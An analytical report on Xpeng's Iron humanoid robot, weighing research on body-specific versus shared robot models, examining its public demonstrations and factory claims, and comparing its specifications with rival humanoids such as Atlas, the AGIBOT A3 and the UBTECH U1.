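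In tests on the real robot, the new design reduced the highest joint torque by 30% and extended the operating time on flat ground by 11%. The same gain would add about ten minutes to Iron's 1.5 hours of work. Any reasonable spring might have produced some of the improvement. The study also combines two of the practices, since engineers chose the mechanism and used an algorithm to set its stiffness.

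### Models that learn from their own robot

Engineers usually train a walking controller in simulation, where falls do no damage. The simulated robot never behaves exactly like the real one, because real gears have friction and real cables stretch. To reduce this difference, Tairan He and colleagues trained a controller in simulation in *ASAP* (2025), ran it on a real humanoid and recorded where its movements diverged from the simulated ones. Using these recordings, they trained a second model to correct the simulation, then continued training the controller in the corrected version.

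This correction reduced errors in following a planned movement by up to 52.7%. On the real robot, it covered only the four degrees of freedom in the ankles, partly because data was limited and partly because the ankles' linkages were hard to simulate. Iron's padding and skin probably make it harder to simulate than a bare robot, so it could benefit more from this kind of correction.

That study used a Unitree G1, which the researchers had not designed. Training a model on the body it will control therefore requires access to the robot and its data, but the company training the model doesn't have to make the robot. The study supports Xpeng's technical claim much more than its commercial one.

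Training on data from a robot's own type of body also seems to help it handle objects. AGIBOT and its research partners recorded more than a million attempts at 217 tasks for *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025). Models trained on these recordings performed 30% better on average than models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of data from many different robots. The tests used AGIBOT's own robots, which favoured its data, but own-body training is supposed to provide that advantage. AGIBOT also checked its recordings carefully, so their quality may explain part of the difference.

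Physical Intelligence, the American company behind the π0 model, let robots learn from their own attempts and from human corrections in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company is a leading advocate of using one model in many bodies, yet it still found that a model benefits greatly from practicing on the robot that will do the job.

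### Programs that design the body

Automatic co-design has produced the most striking results, nearly all in simulation. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021), Gupta and colleagues evolved simulated creatures made of a head and jointed limbs. Each creature started with an untrained controller and had a limited time to learn. The program kept the bodies that performed best after learning and made small changes to them, such as adding a limb or changing a limb's length. Offspring inherited the body but none of the learned skill.

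Each run tested about 4,000 bodies. After ten generations, the creatures took about half as long to learn to perform as well as their ancestors. Because every controller learned from scratch, the improvement had to come from the bodies. Creatures that evolved while moving objects on rough ground also learned new tasks better than those that evolved on flat ground. The study shows that a body can make learning easier, though its creatures did not have to carry batteries or survive repeated falls.

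*BodyGen* (2025), by Lu and colleagues, made the search more efficient. It uses one compact network architecture to design a body and control it, and divides the credit for success more evenly between the design and control stages. It performed 60% better on average than earlier co-design methods, but was not compared with a robot designed by good engineers.

Yue and colleagues studied a case closer to Iron's in *Toward Humanoid Brain-Body Co-design* (2025), which is about humanoids getting up after a fall. Their program starts with a controller trained on several humanoid designs, then alternates between improving the controller and adjusting the body. Average performance rose by about 45% across seven published humanoids. When the program co-designed four humanoids, changes to the body accounted for at least 40% of the improvement on this task.

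Developing a shared controller and a population of bodies together can also make the bodies too similar, as Strgar and Kriegman found in *Accelerated Co-Design of Robots Through Morphological Pretraining* (2025). The program favours designs that its current controller already handles well, so the controller trains on less varied bodies and becomes more specialised. Training the controller on many bodies first avoided this problem and produced better designs.

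Xpeng's engineers could face a similar problem. If they judge each new hand by how well the existing model uses it, they may reject a better hand that would need new training. The company can also try far fewer designs than a simulation can. It counts nine generations of robots, compared with the 4,000 bodies in one of Gupta's runs. Once a production line is running, even a small change to the skeleton can require new tools, tests and spare parts.

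### The case for one model in many bodies

The opposing view is that general knowledge about the world matters most, and that a model should learn it from as many robots as possible. Every robot has to recognise a cup and predict that it will fall if pushed off a table. Teaching this separately to each body wastes data, which is scarce because somebody has to operate a real machine to record it.

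Frequent hardware changes strengthen this argument. Iron's 2025 hand had one more degree of freedom than the new hand, so recordings of commands to the old hand don't exactly match the new one. A company that relies on data from one body therefore makes some of that data less useful whenever it improves the body. A model that can handle many bodies should adapt more easily. He Xiaopeng said in an interview published by KrASIA that he expects advanced robots to take many forms.

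*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) provides unusually direct evidence that one robot's experience can help another. Google DeepMind and its academic partners pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Where a laboratory had little data of its own, a model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often than the laboratory's original method. A larger model, tested on skills missing from the test robot's own data, succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 27.3% for a version trained without the pooled data. When the researchers removed the recordings from another robot that had practised those skills, the rate fell to 42.8%.

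The gain was smaller where data was plentiful. A small model trained on the pooled data did no better than one trained only on the test robot's large dataset, and the researchers needed a bigger model to benefit from the variety. Doshi and colleagues found a similar limit in *Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning* (2024). Their single model controlled 20 kinds of robot, including arms, wheeled robots and a quadcopter, about as well as specialist models did, but sharing data across robots didn't clearly improve performance.

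For *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), Bo Ai and colleagues generated about 1,000 simulated robots and trained walking controllers on different subsets. Adding new bodies to the training data helped the controllers cope with unfamiliar robots much more than adding data from the same bodies. The best controller also worked without further training on two real Unitree robots, one with four legs and one humanoid. Because locomotion seems to depend heavily on the body, these results seriously challenge the idea that each robot needs its own model.

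Companies have reported similar transfer in larger systems. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) that Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, could perform skills that appeared only in the training data of a two-armed table robot. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model (2025) learned household tasks with about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than these recordings, and performance fell when the team removed data from other robots.

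Skild AI, another American company, takes the idea furthest. It says it trained a controller on 100,000 simulated robot bodies over the equivalent of 1,000 years. Its videos show the controller adapting to jammed joints and damaged legs, but not how often it fails. Such adaptation could be valuable in a real robot, because a worn or broken joint effectively gives it a different body.

Data from other robots helps most when a robot has little of its own. Practice on the robot itself becomes more valuable when it already has general skills and must do a particular job reliably. A company could therefore start with a model shared across robots and then train it further on its own robot, as Physical Intelligence does.

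### Xpeng also shares one model between bodies

Xpeng also pursues the opposite approach with WorldGPT, a cloud model that learns from six kinds of machine, including humanoids. It released the model a day before it presented the Turing architecture. According to Gasgoo's *XPENG's WorldGPT aims to unify six types of embodiments with a single* (2026), Xpeng criticises the usual practice of "one machine, one stack", in which engineers build separate software for each type of machine. It argues that parking a car and putting a cup in a holder are essentially the same process, because both require the machine to keep correcting its movement until it reaches a goal.

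Xpeng says a new type of machine needs only a small amount of its own data to calibrate the details of control. If so, most of the intelligence would come from other sources, and the body would matter mainly in the final calibration. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that brain and body must evolve together.

*小鵬發表實體AI模型WorldGPT 汽車與機器人共用單一大腦* (葉, 2026) reports that WorldGPT had taken 12 first places in public tests by 12 November. One was in a Waymo driving test with 4,021 scenes of rare situations. Another was in Meta-World MT50, where the model completed an average of 95.2% of attempts at 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm. 新浪科技 takes the results as proof that training the model on several bodies made it stronger in each field.

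The rankings do not prove that sharing helped, because WorldGPT may have won by being larger or having more data than its rivals. To isolate the effect of sharing, Xpeng would have to compare WorldGPT with a model of the same size trained only on arms. The 95.2% result is also weak evidence about a humanoid with 76 degrees of freedom, because a simulated arm can't fall over.

Volkswagen's Zhongyu 08 is a more practical test of separating the brain from the body. The car uses Xpeng's driving model and two Turing chips, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Wants a Cut of the Global Machine Economy* (2026). Xpeng is selling the brain for another company's machine, although the two companies developed this car together. At the Paris Motor Show in October, Xpeng also offered outside companies its humanoid robot technology and its physical-world model. It has a financial reason to do so. In the third quarter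 of 2026, its gross margin was 67.1% on services and other business, which includes technical services and carbon credits, compared with 13.1% on cars.

These sales are hard to reconcile with He Xiaopeng's prediction that isolated work will lose value. A customer that buys Xpeng's model for its own robot is assuming that the model and the robot can be developed separately, or at least by different companies. Xpeng could answer that its experience building whole machines improves its model, but that is a weaker claim than saying every successful robot company must build whole machines.

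Xpeng describes its cars and robots as "one infrastructure, two products", with separate abilities for each body. This makes sense if the body matters more at some levels of control than at others. A car and a humanoid can use much the same knowledge to recognise a child, but they need different skills to avoid the child, because the car brakes while the robot has to find somewhere to put its foot.

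### What the robot data factory adds

Xpeng's second-generation VLA learned from nearly 100 million driving video clips, which the company equates with 65,000 years of human driving, according to Inside China Auto's *XPeng Announces Robotaxis, Updated ADAS, New Robot, and New Flying Car* (2025). If the clips contained that much video, each would last nearly six hours, so the comparison more likely describes how long a person would have to drive to meet as many unusual situations.

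To learn how tightly to hold a brochure, Iron needs recordings that link what its cameras see with finger positions, joint torques, touch signals and the result of the movement. Driving data cannot teach it this. Xpeng collects such recordings in its robot data factory, which covers at least 250 scenarios across 15 types of job. 东方财富网 reports that the factory uses real robots to train contact, handling and whole-body control.

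The main benefit for Xpeng is that staff can vary a task under controlled conditions. They can repeat the same handover with a glossy brochure, a thick one and a visitor who pulls too early, and record both failures and successes. They can also repeat a task after changing the hand and measure whether performance improved. Because Xpeng changes its hardware often, these repeatable tests may be as valuable as the training data.

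Variety in training can matter a great deal. Physical Intelligence found that π0.5, after training in about 100 homes, performed almost as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. But Xpeng has not said what it counts as a scenario, which could be a different building or only a different object on the same table.

The number of hours is also unknown. If Xpeng collected ten usable hours for each scenario, it would have 2,500 hours. Fifty robots working ten-hour days in showrooms would reach that total in five days, which helps to explain why Xpeng calls mass production a key step towards a "data flywheel", in which robots at work supply data that improves them. But the robots would spend most of those hours walking, standing and talking. Iron's first jobs would therefore provide little data on fine handling, and the data factory would still have to supply most of it.

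### Results that would favour either side

Xpeng could test the value of training on a robot's own data by comparing two models of equal size on Iron. One would learn only from Iron's recordings, while the other would start from WorldGPT and train on a small share of the same recordings. If the WorldGPT version did equally well with a tenth of the Iron data, that would support using one model for many robot bodies. If it needed nearly all the data to catch up, the case for Xpeng's emphasis on the body would look much stronger.

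Testing whether it helps to develop a robot's body and controller together would require trying all four combinations of old and new body and controller. Xpeng could run this test because it has both the 2025 and the 2026 Iron, but it would have to adapt each controller to the other body's different number of joints. A large gain from changing the body and controller together would support the technical claim for developing them together.

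The commercial claim that a model's developer must also build the robot's body needs to be tested on another maker's humanoid. Xpeng could install its model in one, allow a fixed amount of calibration, and give that robot and Iron the same jobs. If the other robot performed as well as Iron, there would be little reason to believe the claim. If Iron did clearly better, that would support Xpeng's case, provided the other robot had comparable hands and sensors.

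Any of these tests would need many attempts. If one version succeeded 80% of the time and another 70%, the difference would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points after 100 attempts with each, too wide to be confident that the first was better. With 400 attempts each, the margin would fall to about 6 points. The tasks should also include objects and rooms absent from the data factory, because a model can do well in a scenario simply because it was trained on it.

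## What public demonstrations and factory tests show

The public evidence on Iron consists of a few live appearances, Xpeng's totals for its factory tests, and one unsuccessful trial on an assembly line. Xpeng has not published any trial that counts Iron's failures over many repetitions of a task.

### The stage appearance of 25 November

Seven Irons appeared at the AI Day. According to Modern Robotics, one walked onstage, gave a speech in Chinese and English, talked with He Xiaopeng and walked back to its charging spot. 智东西 reports that it picked up a microphone to introduce itself. *小鹏机器人IRON可对话，能中英文演讲* (Beijing News, 新京报, 2026) quotes the joke that opened the speech, in which the robot said it was nervous in front of more than 2,000 people but did not yet have a blushing function to show it.

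The robot then took questions. Asked whether it or He Xiaopeng was cleverer, it compared him to the master who designed a precision machine and itself to the one that carries out the work. A foreign journalist asked in English where in Britain it would most like to travel, and 凤凰网 reports that it answered tactfully and teased the press with a question of its own. The answers are not evidence of unusual intelligence, since a chatbot on a phone could handle either question, though Iron also had to stand on two legs while answering.

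He Xiaopeng also asked the robot what colour his clothes were. To answer correctly, it would have had to see him. One 凤凰网 report says that Iron identified the colour with its vision system and responded. Another report on the same site says Iron called the outfit "professional and fitting", which doesn't name a colour. Iron may have named the colour as well, but it could have given the quoted answer without seeing him.

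### What the audience could check

Xpeng says it did not record these exchanges in advance and nobody controlled the robot remotely. Xinhua's *Xpeng's humanoid robot IRON takes the stage* (2026) also describes the conversation as live. The audience could see a real machine walking and talking, but they could not tell by watching whether its speech was prerecorded or its movements were remotely controlled.

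The speech was probably written beforehand, which would be consistent with Xpeng's statement. Xpeng made a similar distinction in November 2025, when an older Iron showed reporters around the company's headquarters. Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day* (2025) reports that Xpeng said the tour was neither teleoperated nor pre-programmed, apart from the speeches about the products.

Journalists' questions are harder to prepare for, unless the company knows them in advance. A hidden operator typing 40 words a minute would need about 45 seconds to write a 30-word answer, so a quick reply was probably not typed. It could still come from a person speaking through voice-changing software. It could also come from a model in a data centre instead of the robot's own chips, though that would not count as human control.

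Autonomous walking is easier to fake. An operator can steer the robot and set its speed with a joystick while the robot's own software keeps it balanced, and this would look the same to the audience as a robot finding its own way.

Xpeng could remove most of the doubt with a simple test. A journalist could hold up a card with a random number and ask Iron to read it aloud, then repeat the test after an independent technician had blocked the robot's wireless connections. If Iron still answered correctly, neither a remote operator nor a data centre could have supplied the answer.

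The suspicion in November 2025 that a person was hiding inside the robot was easier to settle. 凤凰网 reports that Xpeng cut open the covering on the robot's leg while the machine was switched on. Open says He Xiaopeng did the cutting, while Modern Robotics says Xpeng's staff did. The motors and metal inside left no room for a human leg. A year later, He Xiaopeng's voice broke on stage as he recalled the episode.

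### What Iron did live and what Xpeng only described

| Ability | Basis |
|---|---|
| Walking on a stage and answering questions | live, 25 November |
| Picking up a microphone | live, 25 November |
| Greeting visitors and explaining cars | live, from 27 November |
| Walking off the production line | live, 8 September |
| Footsteps of about 52 decibels | figure reported for the walk on stage |
| Lifting a crisp or an egg | description by Xpeng |
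| Climbing slopes and stairs | description by Xpeng |
| Getting up after a fall | description by Xpeng |

The abilities in the last three rows would reveal the most about the robot. Handling an egg tests its sense of touch, and climbing stairs tests whether it can place each foot to within a few centimetres. A microphone is easier to grip than an egg because it is rigid, light and made to be held.

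The noise figure comes from a live walk, but the audience could not confirm it, because a hall with 2,000 people can easily be as loud as 50 decibels before the robot starts walking.

### At the Guangzhou motor show

Two days later, He Xiaopeng invited an Iron to speak at the Guangzhou motor show as Xpeng's "press-conference spokesperson". The robot said it hoped to become as good as a human at selling cars, according to *小鹏机器人广州车展登台演讲* (Securities Times, 证券时报, 2026).

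爱范儿 reports that the eight Irons on Xpeng's stand were on duty throughout the show's opening hours. They therefore met strangers who had not rehearsed with them, which makes this demonstration more interesting than the speech. If the robots charged as often as Xpeng's figures imply, six or seven would have been available at any moment.

Xpeng has not published the robots' working hours, their faults or the number of times its staff stepped in. A log of these would be the best public evidence about Iron so far. If each robot worked for eight hours on the first day, for a total of 64 robot-hours, and none failed, the average time between failures would probably be at least 21 hours. Several such days would support a much higher minimum.

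车界通识 (2026), in *Iron刚上岗就认错CEO，人形机器人成熟度到底够不够？*, writes that He Xiaopeng greeted an Iron at the show after returning from the stand of Xiaomi, a rival maker of phones and cars, and that the robot repeatedly called him Lei Jun, the name of Xiaomi's chief executive. The article carries a notice that AI generated it from public information, so it is not good evidence that the mix-up happened.

A publicity team might well write a joke about a competitor, so such a mistake wouldn't show that the robot was acting without a script, although the article argues that it would. If the mistake was genuine, it would matter for Iron's planned job, where it is supposed to recognise returning customers and remember what they said.

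### What the factory figures measure

Xpeng's figure of more than 80% automation describes how the factory builds the robot. Machines repeat a step more consistently than people do, and they leave records that help engineers trace a fault to the step that caused it. But the percentage does not show how difficult the remaining steps are. If a factory automated 41 of 50 core processes, the nine left to people could still include the slowest, such as fitting a soft skin over the joints.

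In September, an Iron walked off the production line in a workshop tens of metres long, according to 魏帅 (2026) in *IRON走下产线，小鹏把汽车能力装进另一种智能体*. A robot needs accurate readings from every joint in its legs to walk, so the walk is reasonable evidence that this one left the line in good order, but it does not show that the next thousand will.

According to the same article, planned output could reach several thousand robots a month. At that scale, the share of robots that pass inspection the first time matters a lot. Xpeng counts more than 600 inspection items on the line, but that share cannot be worked out from the number of checks alone. If a robot had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 600 independent checks, 55% of robots would pass them all. With a 99.99% chance, 94% would.

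Xpeng also says that Iron must pass more than 1,000 whole-robot tests before it leaves the factory. If each test took a minute and they ran one after another, every robot would need almost 17 hours. Either many of the tests are very short or run at the same time, or Xpeng performs some of them only on samples. Testing a few samples shows whether the design is sound, but catching assembly faults requires testing every robot.

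Iron's legs, feet, hands and other key parts have gone through more than ten million tests, according to 凤凰网. If these tests are movement cycles, they measure wear. A robot that walked for two and a half hours a day at 100 steps a minute would bend each knee about 7,500 times a day. Ten million bends of a single knee would equal 3.7 years of walking at that rate. If Xpeng added up the bends of 20 knees, each knee would have done the equivalent of 67 days.

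A test rig usually repeats one controlled movement. It may leave out the heat under the padding, the sideways shock of a fall or a child pulling on one of the robot's fingers. To judge the result, a buyer would need to know how many parts Xpeng tested, how heavily it loaded them and how many broke.

### The limits that He Xiaopeng has admitted

The most informative factory test was a year-long trial in which Iron tightened screws on Xpeng's assembly line, and it failed. Xpeng chose this task because it thought it was the easiest human job there to replace, according to Electrek, whose reporter attended the 2025 event. But the robot did worse than the employees and cost too much to repair.

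The trial used an earlier Iron, and the new hands and arm joints may do better. Xpeng has not reported a second attempt. In 2025, He Xiaopeng thought that industrial use was probably three to five years away and that safe, useful household robots at scale would take five to ten years.

He has also been frank about the production version, which cannot work in the rain, can use only a few tools and has hands whose abilities are still at an early stage. Xpeng wants Iron to do inspections at its industrial sites, but a robot that cannot go out in the rain could miss many of them during Guangzhou's wet summers.

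Showroom work fits these limits. According to Modern Robotics, He Xiaopeng said demand for guides is clear and the setting is controlled. A guide mostly walks and talks, the two things Iron has done in public, and seldom needs to pick up anything fragile.

### The missing measures

魏帅 lists what a buyer would want to know about a working robot: how often it completes a task, how long it runs without a fault, how often a person has to take over, how quickly it recovers and how much it costs to maintain. Xpeng has published none of these figures for Iron.

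Measuring a success rate takes many attempts. In the table, a rate counts as plausible if a robot with that rate would have at least a 5% chance of achieving the observed run of successes.

| Successes in a row, with no failures | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

By this measure, one flawless performance on stage is consistent with a robot that fails 19 times out of 20. Iron is surely more reliable than that, but the performance alone can't show it. The success rate also depends on what counts as a task. If a tour has ten steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the whole tour goes smoothly only 82% of the time.

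The time between failures determines how much support a fleet needs. If 1,000 Irons each worked ten hours a day and failed on average once every 500 hours, Xpeng would have to handle 20 failures a day. Recovery time can matter just as much. A robot that fails every 100 hours is rarely out of service if it restarts in five minutes, but it is unavailable a sixth of the time if it has to wait 20 working hours for a technician after each failure.

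The amount of human help a robot needs per hour is probably the most important figure for a showroom. If each robot needs five minutes of help an hour, one employee can look after at most 12. If each needs 20 minutes, the limit is three, and the dealer may save very little. He Xiaopeng said the hard part is building robots that cover their costs without constant human help.

California has required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report how often the safety driver took over or the system handed back control. Companies drove on different roads and did not all count takeovers in the same way, but outsiders could still use the reports to follow a number from year to year. Xpeng could publish a similar record from its store trials in early 2027, with the hours worked, the tasks attempted and each time staff had to help.

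## Iron compared with other humanoid robots announced in 2026

Xpeng leaves out reliability figures for Iron. *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026), Boston Dynamics' data sheet for its factory robot Atlas, also lists no success rate or time between failures. A comparison of Iron with its rivals therefore has to rely mainly on specifications, which show more about what each maker designed its robot to do than about how well the robot does it.

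### The rivals

Boston Dynamics, an American company that Hyundai controls, presented the production version of Atlas in January 2026. The Chinese maker AGIBOT followed with two robots for work among the public, the A3 in April (AGIBOT, 2026) and the A3 Ultra, a model for longer shifts, in July. On 30 June another Chinese company, UBTECH, launched the U1, a companion robot for the home. *Starting from 119,800 yuan, UBTECH UWORLD U1 full-channel orders exceed 10,000* (Gasgoo, 2026) lists its sizes and prices.

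The table also includes Unitree's H2, from October 2025, because the company publishes a full breakdown of the robot's joints. A dash marks a missing figure.

| | Iron | Atlas | A3 Ultra | A3 | U1 | H2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Xpeng | Boston Dynamics | AGIBOT | AGIBOT | UBTECH | Unitree |
| Height | 170 cm | 190 cm | 174 cm | 173 cm | 183 cm (male), 168 cm (female) | 182 cm |
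| Weight | 62 kg | 90 kg | 60 kg | 55 kg | 42 kg (male), 35.2 kg (female) | about 70 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 76 | 56 | 51 | – | 88 | 31 |
| Without hands | 34 | – | – | – | – | 31 |
| In each hand | 21 | – | – | – | – | hands optional |
| Touch sensing | over 1,500 points across the body | fingers and palm | – | shoulder | – | – |
| Onboard computer | three Turing chips, 2,250 TOPS | Nvidia chips | – | – | Rockchip RK3588 | up to 2,070 TOPS |
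| Battery life | 1.5 h from a 20-minute charge | 4 h, or 2 h with heavy lifting | up to 8 h | 10 h | 2–4 h | – |
| Load | – | 30 kg sustained, 50 kg briefly | 5 kg per arm | – | – | about 7 kg per arm |
| Price | over 300,000 yuan | – | – | – | 119,800–990,000 yuan | 29,900 US dollars |
| Intended work | showroom guide | factories and warehouses | public and commercial service | shows, education, customer service | companionship | research and industry |

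This comparison leaves out Tesla's third Optimus, which was eight months late and still had no launch date in early December, according to *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (中财网, 2026). *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said on 3 December he expected Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. Musk had already blamed problems with hands, durability and AI for the delay to customer deliveries. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) argues that Xpeng and Boston Dynamics face the same problems. He Xiaopeng lists similar ones, namely touch and reliable hardware.

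Figure 03, from the American company Figure, and NEO, a home robot from 1X, both date from October 2025. Unitree presented two new humanoids in 2026, but neither is close to Iron in purpose. The G1+ is an upgrade of a much smaller robot, with changes to its movement, perception and interaction, according to TechNode's *Unitree launches upgraded G1+ humanoid robot with six major upgrades* (2026). The other, Superman, is built for sprinting and jumping.

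### Where Iron leads and trails on paper

Iron's clearest lead is in touch sensing. Atlas has touch sensors in its fingers and palms, and the A3 has them in its shoulders, whereas Xpeng says Iron's cover its hands and most of its arms, hips, legs and feet. Iron is the only robot in the table with a published number of sensing points, so nobody can calculate the size of its lead.

Iron's total computing power is 9% higher than the H2's. The H2 figure, from the robot directory Heymanoid's *Unitree H2*, is identical to Nvidia's rating for the Jetson Thor, so Iron's real lead could be more than fourfold, depending on how Xpeng counts operations. Rivals may be able to gain the same advantage by buying Xpeng's Turing chips, which Brian Gu says the company is open to selling to other robot makers, according to 孙 (2026), in *何小鹏：人形机器人定价将超30万元*.

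Battery life is Iron's most obvious weakness. Its 1.5 hours from a 20-minute charge is the shortest time in the table, although a full battery may last longer. 智东西's report on Xpeng's launch presentation also gives no figure for the load Iron can carry. Load capacity matters little for a guide who hands out brochures, but it is a main concern in factory work.

### Is 76 more than twice the industry average?

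For He Xiaopeng's claim to be true, the average humanoid must have fewer than 38 degrees of freedom, half of Iron's 76. The four rivals with a published total have 56, 51, 88 and 31, an average of 56.5, and Iron has about a third more than that. Without the U1, which has 88, the average drops to 46, still well above 38.

Only the H2 has fewer than half as many degrees of freedom as Iron, and its total does not include hands. Without hands, Iron has 34 and the H2 has 31. The H2 has six in each leg, seven in each arm, three in the waist and two in the head. If Iron's are arranged as in the earlier reconstruction, its extra three are one in the neck and one in the toes of each foot. The toes of the 2025 Iron had no motors, and if that is still true, Iron's body has only one more motorized joint than the H2's.

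Atlas may well have a more flexible body than Iron. Boston Dynamics does not divide Atlas's 56 degrees of freedom between body and hands on the data sheet, but more than 34 are outside the hands unless each hand has at least 11. The A3 Ultra's 51 could be ten in each hand and the rest in a body like the H2's, but this is a guess.

Xpeng may instead have weighted the average by sales, in which case cheap robots without proper hands would pull it down. For example, if nine out of ten robots sold had 31 degrees of freedom and the tenth had 88, the average would be 36.7 and the claim would be true. But the low average would then mainly reflect that most buyers choose robots with simple hands or none.

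More than half of Iron's 76 degrees of freedom are in its hands, and other companies sell hands with about as many. AGIBOT's OmniHand 3 Ultra-M has 20 active degrees of freedom. If a pair could be made to fit an H2, that robot would have 71, five fewer than Iron. Xpeng's claim is therefore a poor guide to how Iron's body compares with those of its rivals.

### How the job shapes the robot

A showroom guide has to attract people without frightening them. Iron's human proportions, soft covering, warm hands and flexible waist help with this, though they would not help it carry heavy parts such as gearboxes. A guide also spends much of its time gesturing, which requires many small movements but little force.

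Dividing a robot's weight by its degrees of freedom gives a rough idea of its maker's priorities. The result is 1.6 kg for Atlas, 0.8 kg for Iron and less than 0.5 kg for the male U1. The weight includes the frame and battery as well as the motors, but the order fits the robots' jobs, which are lifting for Atlas, walking and gesturing for Iron, and keeping people company for the U1.

UBTECH's U1 looks the most human of these robots. It has silicone skin, keeps eye contact and is sold only to adults (Chang, 2026, *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*). Its neck has two pivots, so its head moves more like a person's. UBTECH claims that its AI model recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy (Global Times, 2026, *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion’*).

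Neither Gasgoo nor Global Times mentions whether the U1 can walk. A man 183 cm tall would usually weigh 70 to 80 kg, so the U1's 42 kg suggests that UBTECH saved a lot of weight in the legs, the battery or both. The AI unit in its Rockchip processor is rated at only 6 TOPS, compared with Iron's 2,250. That may be enough for a small conversation model, but it would be very little for a robot that had to find its way through a crowd. Although the U1 has the most joints of any robot in the table, it is probably built for one of the narrowest ranges of tasks.

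Unitree prioritised leg power in Superman. The company says the robot reaches 12.66 metres per second, slightly faster than Usain Bolt at his peak, and jumps 2 metres from a standing start (TechNode, *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters*, 2026). Iron has no use for such speed, which would carry it across a 20-metre showroom in less than two seconds.

AGIBOT designed the A3 for the stage. The robot uses radio signals to position itself to within centimetres, which lets 100 of them perform in formation. AGIBOT gives the A3's power-to-weight ratio as 0.218 kilowatts per kilogram, or about 12 kilowatts if the ratio applies to its full weight. That much power must be for short bursts such as jumps, because it would drain a 2-kilowatt-hour battery in ten minutes.

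### Iron and Atlas

Atlas is the most useful contrast with Iron because both robots' makers belong to the car industry but started with different jobs for them. A car factory might need a robot to take 30 kg parts from a rack and place them in order on a trolley all day.

The first difficulty is balance. A heavy part held in front of the body moves the combined centre of mass forwards:

forward shift = load × distance in front ÷ (load + robot's weight)

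If the part is 40 cm in front of the robot's own centre of mass, the shift is 10 cm for Atlas and 13 cm for Iron. Both robots would have to lean back to keep their balance, Iron further than Atlas. Iron's motors would also have to hold a part weighing almost half as much as the robot. Atlas's extra 28 kg helps with this, as does its reach of 2.3 metres.

The robot then has to turn from the rack to the trolley. Boston Dynamics says Atlas has fully rotational joints, so it could turn its upper body without moving its feet. Iron could not easily do this, because its continuous skin would twist and tear if a joint kept turning. Seeing its chest face backwards would also alarm customers when Iron works as a greeter.

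Atlas's battery lasts about two hours of heavy lifting or four hours of lighter work. The robot then walks to a charging station and changes its own battery in 3 minutes. A battery charges in 1.5 hours, so the spare is ready before the one in use runs out, and two are enough for continuous work. With heavy loads, Atlas could work about 23.4 hours a day, compared with 19.6 hours for an Iron that had to stop and charge. Swapping batteries requires a bay that opens quickly, which is harder to hide under soft padding and skin.

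Atlas has an IP67 rating, so it keeps out dust and survives brief immersion in water, and it works at temperatures from −20 to 40°C. Iron can withstand splashes but not rain. A technician can replace any of Atlas's limbs in under five minutes, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. Xpeng has not described a similarly quick repair for Iron, and technicians would first have to get past its skin.

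Atlas and Iron also differ in how they are controlled. Boston Dynamics says Atlas can work autonomously, be steered by tablet, or be teleoperated with a virtual-reality headset. A factory manager can accept some remote help if the parts arrive on time. But Xpeng stresses that nobody controlled Iron on stage, because much of a robot guide's appeal is that it seems to act for itself. Atlas also connects to the software that tracks a factory's parts and orders, while Iron is supposed to remember customers.

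Many of Atlas's advantages would be drawbacks in a showroom. If it had the same proportions as Iron, a fall would release about 840 joules, compared with 517 for Iron. Atlas has no soft skin to cushion an impact, and at 1.9 metres tall it would be taller than most customers. It can detect people and work without a safety fence, but Boston Dynamics developed those features for workplaces, where adults know what the machine does.

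Atlas also has slightly better evidence of factory work. In October 2025, a research version sorted roof racks for the assembly line at a Hyundai factory in Georgia without human control, The Decoder reports, citing CBS News. Iron failed its factory trial, which involved tightening screws. The tasks are too different to rank the robots, since a loose grip is enough to sort roof racks but not to tighten screws. The Decoder's report gives no count of dropped or misplaced racks.

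### Rivals for Iron's own job

The A3 Ultra is much closer to Iron. It is 4 cm taller and 2 kg lighter, and AGIBOT also intends it for long shifts in public and commercial spaces. AGIBOT promises up to eight hours of battery life, while Iron would need about five charging breaks in a ten-hour day. These breaks would take Iron away from customers for about 100 minutes in total, unless it can talk while it charges.

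AGIBOT says the older A3 runs for ten hours and that its battery can be swapped in 10 seconds. If the robot used 200 watts on average, ten hours would require 2 kilowatt-hours, or nearly 7 kg of battery at the energy density Xpeng claims for Iron. At 400 watts, the battery would weigh more than 13 kg, about a quarter of the robot's weight. The ten hours therefore probably include a lot of standing still, which is realistic for a receptionist but not for a guide who walks all day.

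Iron's advantages are its sense of touch and possibly its hands. A sensor in the A3's shoulder can detect a tap from someone who wants attention, while Iron should also notice a child leaning on its leg. A dealer who mainly wants a robot to welcome visitors may not pay extra for these. They would matter more if the robot had to shake hands, pass objects to people or move through a tight crowd.

### Figures that makers count differently

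Degree-of-freedom counts are particularly hard to compare for hands, because makers may or may not include the forearm. Tesla described an earlier Optimus hand as having 22 degrees of freedom plus three in the forearm, according to The Decoder, and AGIBOT gives the same "22+3" figure for its OmniHand 3 Ultra-T. Including the forearms could add six degrees of freedom to the count for a robot with two such hands, which is the entire difference between the 2025 and 2026 Irons.

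Makers also define a degree of freedom differently. AGIBOT counts 51 "active" degrees of freedom in the A3 Ultra, so each should have a motor. Chang describes the U1's 88 as servo joints, which also implies motors. Without a motor count from Xpeng, Iron's total may not be comparable with either.

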